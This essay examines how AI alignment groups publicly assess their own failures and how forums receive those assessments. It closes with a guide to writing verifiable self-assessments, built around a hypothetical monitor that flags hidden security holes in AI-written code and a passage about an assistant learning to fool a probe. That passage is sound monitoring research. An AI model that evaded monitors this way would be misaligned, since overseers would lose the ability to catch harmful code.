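Funding is the most obvious pressure against candour, and it comes from few sources. The 2024 catalogue lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors to many independent groups, so a group that admits a failure to either one is admitting it to a donor that controls much of the funding available to it. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for the catalogue, which is further evidence of this concentration but not evidence that it influenced any entry.

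A team that wants recruits also has a reason to describe a failed project as a source of lessons, and junior researchers who built their early careers on an agenda suffer when its leader disowns it. An employer that reviews publications can delay or soften a verdict before outsiders see it. A company can avoid having to admit failure by publishing no aims. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, OpenAI had no public alignment agenda, only one researcher's personal views, so it had no stated aim to fall short of.

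Secrecy for safety reasons is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell a legitimate reason to withhold results from a convenient one. The checklist helps a little. MIRI's policy can explain why its 2020 update has no test and no numbers, since either might have revealed the method. It does not explain leaving out how many people and months a secret project took, because a competitor could learn very little from those figures about how the project worked.

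Admitting a fault can also help the person who admits it. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports experiments in which researchers who criticised their own earlier findings lost no trust, and those who announced reforms gained some. Researchers who presented their findings as fixed and definite did worse than a neutral control. The participants were members of the public, not funders or colleagues. But most statements about a change of strategy also admit a fault and announce a better way of working, so an author who knows that this can gain trust has an incentive to make the fault sound worse than it was.

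Researchers may also be tempted to condemn old work because they already want to leave it. Turner noticed something like this in himself when he became excited about a new theory. Readers can check for this by comparing the verdict with the data, which shows that Redwood's follow-up was a little too harsh, and by looking at dates. If the reasons for a verdict were available long before the new project began, something other than those reasons probably prompted the verdict. The reasons may still be right, but the timing is poor evidence that the researcher had learned something new.

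The checklist can't detect exaggeration by itself. Someone who overstates a failure, with numbers, will score well.

### An open field or a flattering sample?

There is a good case that alignment research is unusually open. Its researchers can publish verdicts on their own work that no journal would take, on forums where critics can reply underneath. Redwood and Turner marked their original documents without needing a journal's permission, whereas psychologists who want to correct an article may face delays or reluctance from the publisher. In psychology, a far larger discipline, a campaign lasting more than a year collected only 13 statements.

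But the comparison makes alignment researchers look more candid than they are, because the psychologists admitted to something more embarrassing. Their rules required an empirical result that the author's own errors had undermined, and hardly any of the ten documents in the table would have qualified. Kantamneni and Engels come closest, since they traced one apparent success to picking the best method by its test scores. The others mostly withdraw a hope, a framing or a claim of usefulness. "This was less useful than we thought" is easier to write than "I chose the analysis that gave the answer I wanted", and somebody in alignment probably has reason to write the second.

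Most authors in the table also had other work to move to, as MIRI did when it turned to policy. The table leaves out people who left the field after their agenda failed and people who never had an audience. The sample is therefore flattering, because it includes only failures after which the authors stayed in the field. It supports the claim that well-known alignment groups often explain disappointments in public, but it doesn't show how often others do.

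According to *Methodology*, the 2025 compilers contacted people connected with most of the agendas they had marked as silent or inactive, to check for work they had missed. With fairly little extra effort, they could ask the same people why they stopped and whether they had ever said so in public, and publish the answers anonymously, as the psychologists did.

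## What happens after publication: how the field responds

Researchers who explain a change of mind on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum can expect thanks within days. It takes much longer to learn whether readers remembered what the post claimed, or whether anyone changed their work because of it.

### Thanks, and what readers were thanking for

LessWrong's moderators curate a few posts, recommending them to the whole readership. The moderator who curated the March 2025 report by Smith and colleagues liked it for giving negative results, explaining a larger change of mind and seeming "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". The first two reasons would have been enough.

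Curation also brought the report to the site's podcast feed, which narrates every curated post and every post with at least 125 points. The feed carried it under its full title, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. An early listing of Nanda's posts gives the report 107 points, so votes alone would not have got it in at that stage. In the same listing, a four-minute post on why good research judgement doesn't guarantee good strategic judgement had 288 points, while the post announcing more negative results on probing had 30. The report takes 29 minutes to read, which may partly explain why it scored lower than the four-minute post, but votes look like a poor guide to how much evidence a post contains.

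Redwood's correction, written by dmz, scored 143 points, against 142 for the post it corrected. More than a year later, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that the correction had made him hopeful that people who overstate something can say "oops", learn and move on. He thought Redwood had not made a similar error since. He had given feedback on the correction before it came out, so he was not a detached judge. Another reader thought the correction might have gone too far and been unfair to what the team had accomplished.

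The correction received only 12 comments, and nobody answered two of the better questions. One reader asked whether anyone planned to repeat the work with the larger models that had since appeared. Another asked what the team meant by giving a capable AI "the right incentives", which was the basis for its remaining optimism.

Praise for candour is hard to tell apart from agreement with the conclusion. Under Malo Bourgon's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called MIRI's new strategy timely and humble, and said they had wanted MIRI to do this for a while. Another reader, who expected the change to do more harm than good, did not mention humility. Praise from someone who rejects the conclusion is better evidence that the field values candour for its own sake. Sam Marks thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its sparse probing experiments, but he called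 the results valuable and said he was grateful for them.

Readers of the MIRI thread seem to have minded rudeness more than distrust. One commenter sneered that the institute's earlier talk of dying with dignity was deceptive. Readers downvoted the comment heavily, but in the forum's separate vote on agreement, more agreed with it than disagreed. The commenter apologised for the tone and left the remark up so that MIRI would see how many people shared the distrust.

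### Hendrycks's thanks and his accusation

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for the December 2025 post on pragmatic interpretability and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He also wrote that mechanistic interpretability had dominated for years and that its outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a "genius worship culture" and gave as his example Chris Olah, whom he called a close friend of the community's inner circle.

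So many readers disagreed that Hendrycks added a note in which he said he was surprised and asked them to mark which parts they rejected. The replies mostly discussed whether great individuals shape history, with Alexander the Great as a test case, and nobody asked what exactly Hendrycks had foreseen.

Hendrycks has a better claim to foresight than most critics who speak up after a failure. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, and he linked to criticisms he had made before the DeepMind team's pivot. But leaving a topic off a list doesn't predict how or when it will fail. A person who bets against every ambitious project will also be right most of the time, and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar point in defence of Redwood. The DeepMind team had also given up only on complete reverse-engineering, not on interpretability as a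 whole, and still valued partial understanding.

Hendrycks himself has expressed doubts about foresight, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H that common sense is too unreliable a guide to deep learning, where findings are often unintelligible even in hindsight. In the 2023 argument about Redwood, he preferred to compare its work with earlier work on text rather than with image classifiers, and what looks foreseeable depends on that choice. A critic who wants credit for foresight should be able to show a dated forecast and the other agendas they expected to fail, including any that later succeeded.

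### How a limited verdict becomes a total one

The title of the March report mentions both the negative results and a decision to work less on autoencoders, so readers could easily assume the results were the whole reason for the decision.

The confusion began on X, where Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, objected that learning without labels is the only way to find out something new about a model. Nanda replied that finding unknown things remained promising and that the team had tested other hopes. Later in the exchange he admitted it was "kinda awkward" to present his overall change of mind together with research that was only one factor in it, though the more emotionally salient one.

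Others then repeated the report without the clarification. *Why SAE in LLM is false*, a LessWrong post, cites the report as evidence that academics are deeply sceptical, and argues that the most basic mathematical assumptions behind autoencoders are wrong. Smith and colleagues did not argue this, and they had found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in a dataset.

An article by Hendrycks, quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, is more careful. It correctly reports that DeepMind had deprioritised autoencoders after disappointing results, and that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. But the quoted passage leaves out the use that Nanda still thought promising, so a reader would not guess that the team considered the matter partly open.

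Supporters of a verdict overstate it too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the December post, claims that the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that simple tools reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss. The DeepMind team had written only that autoencoders did not beat the simple method, which does not mean that autoencoders missed what it found.

A slogan can sometimes damage a method's reputation before people read the result behind it. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, someone asked about "dead salmon news", a reference to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because of lax statistics. The news was that sparse autoencoders seem to find meaningful features even in networks with random weights. One reply said that the result was valid but that the software used to label the features could explain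 part of it. This result came from outside researchers, but a self-assessment that names a popular method is likely to get a similar response.

Stating a study's limits clearly helps less than one might hope. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they could not discount autoencoders' usefulness on other tasks, yet *Position* reports that a series of negative results had added to general scepticism. A comment under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* instead said that readers who only ever wanted to use autoencoders for discovery could treat the results as unimportant, while those who meant to use them for probing with little data should change their minds a good deal more. Such specific advice is harder to turn into a slogan, but fewer people would see it in a comment.

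A field that publishes its setbacks may also look worse than one that doesn't, so ranking research areas by the number of failures they admit would penalise the candid ones. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, annotates a song that mocks interpretability research. According to the notes, the phrase is an exaggeration, since the song is only about sparse coding and causal interventions, in which researchers change a network's internals to see what happens. The notes also say that interpretability researchers agonise over their setbacks more than people in other areas of AI, and recommend more introspection for everyone. They compare interpretability with post-training, the later stages of training a model, which had far more influence and money when the song was written. Some reports said that post-training's supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and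 other papers found the opposite.

### Whether the correction travels with the original

LessWrong shows which other posts link to a given post, and Redwood's correction has 11 of these links. One is from the original announcement, which carries the notice about its tone. Others are from a widely read critique of interpretability and from a list of research directions that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. So people on the site found the correction, but we can't tell from the links what they took from it.

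Academic papers, however, normally cite the conference paper and not a forum post. Redwood's team said it would update the paper with its later, lower estimate of how much the attack software helps, so readers of the updated version should see it. The team's regret about tone concerned the announcement, so it matters little to someone citing the experiment. The team's admission that its classifier had not learned from its adversarial examples matters much more, and readers of the paper alone could miss it.

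Turner put his disclaimer in the power-seeking paper itself, which is the better place for it, but authors who copy the reference from someone else's bibliography still won't see it.

No published count seems to exist of how many later papers cite either work together with its correction. A count would be fairly easy for the power-seeking paper. Someone could take 50 papers that cite it and appeared after the disclaimer, then sort them by whether they apply the theorems to trained systems, mention that the theorems concern optimal policies, or cite the paper only as background. The size of the first group would show how often the mistake that worries Turner happens.

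### A second verdict a year later

Since November 2019, LessWrong has run an annual review in which readers reassess posts that are one to two years old. The site's editors call it "kind of like our site's peer review process". It happens after the hype has faded and any flaws have had time to surface, unlike ordinary peer review.

The review takes up most of December and January:

1. Readers cast preliminary votes to nominate posts.
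2. For four weeks, people write reviews of the nominated posts and argue about them. Authors can review their own.
3. For two weeks, readers vote again on the posts that received at least one review.

The final vote is quadratic. Each voter has a limited number of points, and each increase in the strength of a vote on a post uses more points than the last, so voters have to decide how much they care about each post. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* asked people to spend about 30 minutes on nominations and to write two short reviews. It listed rewarding work that lasts as one purpose of the review.

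Later review suits self-assessments well. An author can say whether a verdict has held up, and a reader can check whether a team that promised to do better did so. Habryka's review of Redwood, for example, considered how Redwood had behaved after the correction, which nobody could have done in September 2022.

The process has weaknesses. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 94 people wrote reviews, a small group for the 196 posts that received at least one review and a positive total. The site displayed the top 50 as the best of the year. The organiser credited Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, with keeping things going. In a discussion called *Are we full of bullshit?*, one participant complained that only very active users were likely to spend all their points, so they would have more influence. The same person pointed to a post that had reached the final vote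 without a review, so the editors do not seem to strictly enforce the rule requiring one. Members of the site argue every year about whether the exercise is worth the time.

The review is also meant to find the best posts, not the most mistaken ones. A correction that few people noticed may never be nominated, and a failed agenda that nobody wrote about can't be. The two DeepMind posts of 2025 and Max Harms's critique of his own proposal should become eligible in December 2026. By then readers will have seen another year of work on autoencoders and can judge whether the DeepMind team's limited verdict was about right.

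### Whether anybody moved because of it

The dates suggest that the changes of direction around DeepMind's report began before it appeared, although self-assessments tend to get the credit for changes that happen at about the same time. The team advertised jobs in applied interpretability on 24 February 2025 and published its report on 26 March. Arthur Conmy had moved most of his own work elsewhere after the initial experiments, before the report existed. The "dead salmon" discussion, apparently from February, mentions that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, had already diversified into methods that study a network's weights instead of its activations. All of these people had seen some of the same disappointing results, which also led to the report.

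The DeepMind team's report also did not stop other people's research on autoencoders, and the team had not asked them to stop. *Steering LLMs?*, by two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, calls itself a "partial rebuttal" in favour of autoencoders, and several other groups published on them in 2026. More of this work may now compare autoencoders with simple baselines, but Kantamneni and colleagues were calling for that at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed.

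Redwood's correction listed specific open questions that other researchers could work on, such as whether training on weak attacks protects a model against stronger ones, and how often developers need to update the model. Readers suggested methods, and one proposed a technique from Meta in which a classifier guides the generator word by word instead of filtering finished continuations. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

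In MIRI's case, a commenter predicted that the institute would probably fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research. The second effect is plausible, and it would be a serious harm if MIRI is too pessimistic. It is also very hard to check, because there is no record of the people who never entered a field. The end of MIRI's own agent foundations team a few months later doesn't confirm it, because the leaders' pessimism explains both the new strategy and the loss of the team.

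Open Philanthropy's link to the Redwood correction is the closest thing to evidence that a self-assessment affected funding. Someone there thought the correction worth citing in a list of work to fund, but the link doesn't show that any grant went to a different project as a result. Stronger evidence would be a grant-maker or researcher who changed plans after reading a self-assessment and said so, when people who had seen the same results but not the self-assessment had kept their plans.

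### What admitting error does to a reputation

Research in other fields suggests that scientists fear admitting error more than they should. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which a finding failed to replicate. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a reputation, and admitting to being wrong did less harm than not admitting it.

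Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. People judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to new evidence than by whether their first result was true. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. The surveyed researchers agreed, but believed the scientist with exciting results would get more of the rewards.

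The third kind of evidence comes from real careers. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, compared scientists' earlier papers with closely matched papers by other people. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but there was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. This doesn't prove that reporting the error protected them, because scientists who report their own errors have probably made honest mistakes, whereas many other retractions involve fraud. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that retractions hurt eminent scientists more than others only in cases of fraud or misconduct, so the type of error matters.

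These findings apply only partly to alignment. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's scenarios the failure was already public, so a researcher who didn't admit it had to deny it or stay silent in front of people who knew. MIRI in 2020 could have kept quiet about research that no outsider had seen, and Ought did keep quiet about why its experiments ended. When nobody else knows about a failure, staying silent does far less damage to a researcher's reputation than it did in the scenarios.

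The gap between esteem and rewards may also be wider in a small field. Readers can admire an honest report while the few large funders fund somebody with a more exciting plan. But people who know one another can see whether an apology changed anything, so an honest team can regain their trust in a way it couldn't with strangers reading a journal. Ziegler later got a job testing Anthropic's alignment work, so his admission didn't end his career, but people whose careers did suffer are less likely to be noticed.

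Criticising other people may feel riskier than criticising oneself. Redwood's researchers put their names to their admissions, while the critics who assessed Redwood in 2023 stayed anonymous.

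## Writing a self-assessment that others can check

Admitting an error seems to hurt researchers less than they fear, but the admission helps others only if they can check it. Whether they can depends mostly on what the team wrote down before it knew the result. Suppose a team is building a monitor, a language model that reads the code an AI assistant writes and flags any that contains a deliberately hidden security hole. The team predicts that its monitor will catch 90% of the code with these holes and falsely flag 1% of the harmless code.

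### Before the work starts

On the first day, the team should record four things:

- the goal, which is a monitor good enough that engineers no longer have to read every change the assistant makes;
- a test with a baseline, here 400 bad outputs and 10,000 harmless ones that nobody will touch until the end, with a linear probe on the assistant's activations as the competitor;
- a predicted result, which is 90% for the monitor and 70% for the probe, both at a 1% false-alarm rate;
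- a condition for stopping: if the monitor doesn't beat the probe by at least five percentage points after six months, the team will stop and publish the result.

The prediction should include the false-alarm rate because a monitor could catch every bad output by flagging everything. The size of the test matters too. For a catch rate near 62%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way with 400 bad outputs, but about 13 points with 50, and the team could not then confidently tell a 62% monitor from a 71% probe.

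The stopping condition needs a date and a number, and teams will find it the hardest part to write because people don't want to plan for failure in the first week. Psychologists have a useful format for this kind of rule, the IF-THEN statement. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) recommends it wherever a later choice depends on the results, and advises researchers to say what they won't do as well as what they will. In one of its examples, researchers who need unpublished data commit to giving up on an author after two unanswered requests. The monitor team can likewise commit to retraining only once, on more data, if the first version falls short.

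The team should keep the plan somewhere it can't edit unnoticed. Preregistration means filing a research plan before collecting the data, or at least before analysing them. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the plan must carry a timestamp, and any change to it must leave a record. The Open Science Framework, a public repository, lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, and AsPredicted, a simpler service, lets them keep it private indefinitely. So a team that fears giving away a dangerous idea can still show later what it predicted.

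The record also protects researchers from misremembering their own work. *Towards open, reliable, and transparent ecology and evolutionary biology* says that "our current selves are often unreliable narrators of our past conduct." Even a careful researcher can leave gaps in the record. John Wentworth works on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would summarise the world with the same concepts, such as the temperature of a gas. In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, he repeated the forecast he had published a year earlier, a better than even chance that his approach would work before advanced AI killed everyone. He added that he had privately expected it to take about eight years, and that progress was in line with this. Readers can check the first forecast against the 2021 text, but they can't check the second, because he published it only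 when he reported being on schedule.

Binney and colleagues accept that preregistration may not suit open-ended, exploratory studies, which can start without a hypothesis. A team doing such a study can still write down what it should have by a certain date, for example one idea precise enough to test. It can also change the plan later. Binney and colleagues call a preregistration "a plan not a prison", but want researchers to report each change and the reason for it.

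### When to write, and who should do it

Software engineers who run large online services have a well-developed routine for writing about failure. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the postmortem, a written record of a serious incident that covers its impact, its causes, the response and how the team will stop it happening again. Teams agree beforehand on what triggers a postmortem, such as any data loss or an outage above a certain length, and anyone with a stake in the incident can ask for one.

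A research team could decide to write a self-assessment whenever it meets its stopping condition, the baseline outperforms its method, it no longer believes a claim it has published, or most of its members have moved to other work. The last case is important because people can gradually leave a project without any experiment having failed.

If a team writes its assessment immediately, the logs and the people are still there, but the team may be too tired or angry to be fair, and other groups' results may soon change the assessment. After a year, the team can judge the result better but will remember its decisions less well. The monitor team can do both by writing a full account within a month and adding a short dated addendum a year later.

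The choice of author is more difficult:

- The team knows the work best but has a stake in how it looks.
- A departing member has less to lose inside the organisation and may say what colleagues won't, as Abram Demski did about secrecy at MIRI. But he or she may also have a grievance, or want a reference, and usually loses access to the data.
- An outsider has no stake in the project. Without the team's help, however, he or she can judge only what the team published.

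Google combines the first and the last. The team writes the draft, and senior engineers then check whether the team has kept the important data, described the full impact and traced the cause deeply enough. Google writes that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." The monitor team should write its own account and give one named outsider access to its logs and permission to publish a disagreement.

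### Yearly review, single postmortem or paper

A yearly review makes it easy to compare a researcher's plans with what followed. In *My AGI safety research* for 2024, Steven Byrnes planned to think about the overall problem of safe AI first and then probably return to neuroscience. A year later, he reported that he had worked directly on alignment as planned, and that neuroscience had not been a focus. He had also given up for now on a piece about worlds with several competing AI systems. He wrote that both of his broad plans for aligning brain-like AI had "severe issues" that might not be solvable. His goal for 2026 is to make progress towards a solution or towards a proof that none exists. The goal has no test or milestone, so readers have to rely on Byrnes's own judgement of how far he got.

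Wentworth's reviews are easier to check because he included dates. He expected to spend about three of his eight years on the core concepts and five on getting the theory to work in practice, with some overlap. Counting from 2021, the core concepts should have been mostly in place by the end of 2024. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, he described one solid mathematical "foothold" and a wide-open search for the next. He didn't compare this with the old schedule, but one reader asked how his timelines had changed, and another thought he was making little progress relative to how close he had said he was.

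This form has weaknesses too. Byrnes admitted in 2024 that he had skipped the previous year's review. A personal review may be more about the person's year than the research. In *Intellectual progress in 2022* (2023), the head of research at Conjecture reported gaining a tacit sense of how startups work but much less explicit knowledge. Readers can learn little from this about whether Conjecture's approach to alignment was any good. Organisations often write their reviews for donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, opened its review of 2025 with a request for $400,000.

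A single postmortem suits a project with a clear end, because it covers everything in one place. Agreeing in advance on what will trigger the postmortem makes it harder to skip.

A paper is the best format for a self-assessment when the verdict rests on one experiment. In psychology, researchers can submit a Registered Report. Reviewers assess the question and method before the researchers collect any data, and the journal can then commit to publishing whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 56% of the main results in a sample of 71 Registered Reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers may choose the format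 for ideas they already doubt, but it is hard to believe that ordinary research succeeds 96% of the time.

Registered Reports make it harder to change plans. Binney and colleagues looked at the 62 that *Cortex*, the journal that introduced the format, accepted between 2018 and 2022. Only one involved patients with a neuropsychological condition, although nearly half of the journal's ordinary articles did. Patients are hard to recruit, and studies of them often have to change plan. A research agenda in a fast-moving field is at least as unpredictable. The monitor team could not use the format for its six months of building, but it could for its final test, since the free platform Peer Community In Registered Reports takes studies from any field.

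### Drafting in five columns

After six months, the monitor catches 248 of the 400 bad outputs, or 62%, and the probe catches 284, or 71%. The team has met its condition for stopping. Before writing any prose, it should fill in a table:

| Claim | Test | Result | Explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor will catch 90% of bad outputs at 1% false alarms | 400 bad and 10,000 harmless outputs | 62% | It learns slowly from examples | The team stops work on it |
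| The monitor will beat a linear probe | The same outputs and false-alarm rate | The probe caught 71% | The assistant's activations may hold clues that its code doesn't | The company tries the probe first |
| The monitor's software works | 100 outputs with obvious holes, such as a password in plain text | 97 caught | No sign of a fault | A software fault is an unlikely excuse for the 62% |
| Engineers can stop reading every change | None | None | The team never got that far | The team withdraws the claim |

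The last row is the easiest to leave out, because no experiment failed. But it was the original goal, and somebody at the company may still be planning around it. A team with little time could publish just the table and a paragraph. Google advises organisations new to postmortems to start with a very basic procedure.

The third row follows another of Henderson and Chambers's recommendations, that each study include checks whose results don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true, so that a failed set-up isn't mistaken for evidence against the hypothesis.

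### Idea, execution or setting

Teams are most tempted to guess when filling in the explanation column. The monitor may have failed because the idea was wrong, the team carried it out badly, or the test setting was unfair to it. Each possibility needs its own small experiment.

If the idea is wrong, the code may not contain enough clues. To find out, the team gives security experts plenty of time to review the same 400 outputs, and they catch 320, or 80%. So most of the clues are there, though 90% was probably too much to expect from reading code alone.

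If the execution was poor, more training data should help. A version of the monitor trained on half as many examples catches 58%, so doubling the data added four points. If that trend continued, the monitor would need about 11 times as much data to reach 76%, the score the project needed to continue, and 128 times as much to reach 90%. The failure is therefore an execution problem in principle, but the team can't afford enough data to fix it with this method.

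To check the setting, two engineers read the 152 outputs that the monitor missed and decide that 12 were harmless. Removing those 12 raises the monitor's score to 64% and the probe's to as much as 73%. Because the engineers read only the monitor's misses, the correction will favour the monitor unless the team also checks the labels on the outputs the monitor caught.

### Blame and disagreement

Google's postmortems are blameless. The writers assume that everybody had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had, and then ask why that information was incomplete. Suppose the monitor team did not run the probe until its fifth month. Writing "Our engineer never got round to the baseline" would embarrass the engineer without helping anyone avoid the mistake. If the team writes "We gave nobody the job of building a baseline", the next team will know to assign that job. Google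 also rewards openness. After one engineer immediately reversed a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes, colleagues gave the engineer two small bonuses and thousands of staff applauded.

Google's approach transfers only partly to research. Its engineers usually write for colleagues about a fault they can repair, whereas the leader of a research agenda may have raised money by promising that it would work. Assuming that everyone acted sensibly could hide a bad decision. The team should therefore describe the decisions, who had the authority to make them and why they seemed right, without judging anyone's character.

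The team should report disagreements just as precisely. Suppose one of the five researchers thinks the test was too easy for the probe. She argues that if a company trained its assistant to get past the probe, the activations might no longer reveal the security hole, but the hole would still be in the code. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the monitor would do better than the probe in that case. The team should print her argument in her own words, along with her estimate, under her name if she agrees. "Some of us remain more optimistic" would leave out a prediction that somebody could test.

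### Correcting the original and limiting the verdict

The January announcement needs a notice at the top, as Redwood's first post has. Byrnes goes further with his 15-part introduction to brain-like AI, where every post ends with a log of changes. He has also replaced a flawed post in another series with a rewritten one, which is kind to new readers, but an author who does this should keep the old version available for anyone who wants to know what changed. The monitor team's notice could read:

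> Update, July: the 90% in this post was a prediction. In the final test, the monitor caught 62% of bad outputs and a linear probe caught 71%. We no longer expect the monitor to replace human review. The description of the test data is still accurate.

The team should also say which conclusions its result supports. Outsiders can conclude that this monitor, with this training, was worse than a probe at finding security holes in one assistant's code. They should not conclude that monitors can't work, since the experts found 80% of the holes by reading, or that the probe is good enough, since it missed 116 of 400 bad outputs.

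Finally, the team says which results would make it reconsider its conclusion. One is a monitor from any group that beats the probe by five points on the same test. Another is an assistant that has learned to fool the probe, bringing the probe's catch rate below 50%. Other groups need the test data to compare their monitors with the probe. Publishing all of it would let future models train on it, so the team might release half and test monitors on the other half on request.

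### A weak and a strong version

Here is a weak version of the key paragraph:

> Our project explored whether AI monitors can help developers notice problems in code. The monitor performed well on clear cases, but overall results fell somewhat short of our hopes. We learned valuable lessons that will inform our future work. Our experience suggests that reading a model's outputs will not be enough to keep it safe.

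And a strong one:

> In January we predicted that our monitor would catch 90% of bad outputs with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It caught 62%, after five people had worked on it for six months. A linear probe that one of us built in two weeks caught 71%. We had agreed to stop unless the monitor beat the probe by five points, so we have stopped. Experts found 80% of the holes by reading the same code, so the code does contain clues, but doubling our training data added only four points. We don't know whether another training method would do better. One of us expects the monitor to beat the probe against an assistant that has learned to fool the probe, and explains why below.

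The weak paragraph is hard to contradict because nobody can fail to "explore" something. The good performance it reports on clear cases refers to the 100 obvious holes, which were only a check on the software. The strong paragraph lets critics ask why the team spent six months on the monitor before spending two weeks on the probe, or whether five points was a sensible margin. It also reports the cost, which the weak paragraph leaves out.

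### Common failures and their signs

- The team restates its goal more modestly after the fact. The sign is a verb such as "explore" or "better understand" where the first document had a number.
- The team praises the lessons it learned without naming any. The sign is a sentence that would fit any project. A real lesson changes what somebody does, such as building the probe in the first week.
- The team draws a verdict on a whole field from one project. The sign is that the subject changes between the results and the conclusion, as when "the monitor" becomes "reading a model's outputs".
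- The team keeps the number and changes the condition. A monitor that catches 90% of bad outputs may do so with false alarms on 9% of the harmless ones, which in this test would mean 900 of them instead of 100. The sign is a catch rate with no false-alarm rate beside it.
- The team lets a deadline pass without mentioning it. The sign is a new date in the next update. Wentworth avoided this in 2022, when he wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of the year, and that this "basically didn't happen". He also said where much of his time had gone, which was to conferences, workshops and training other researchers.
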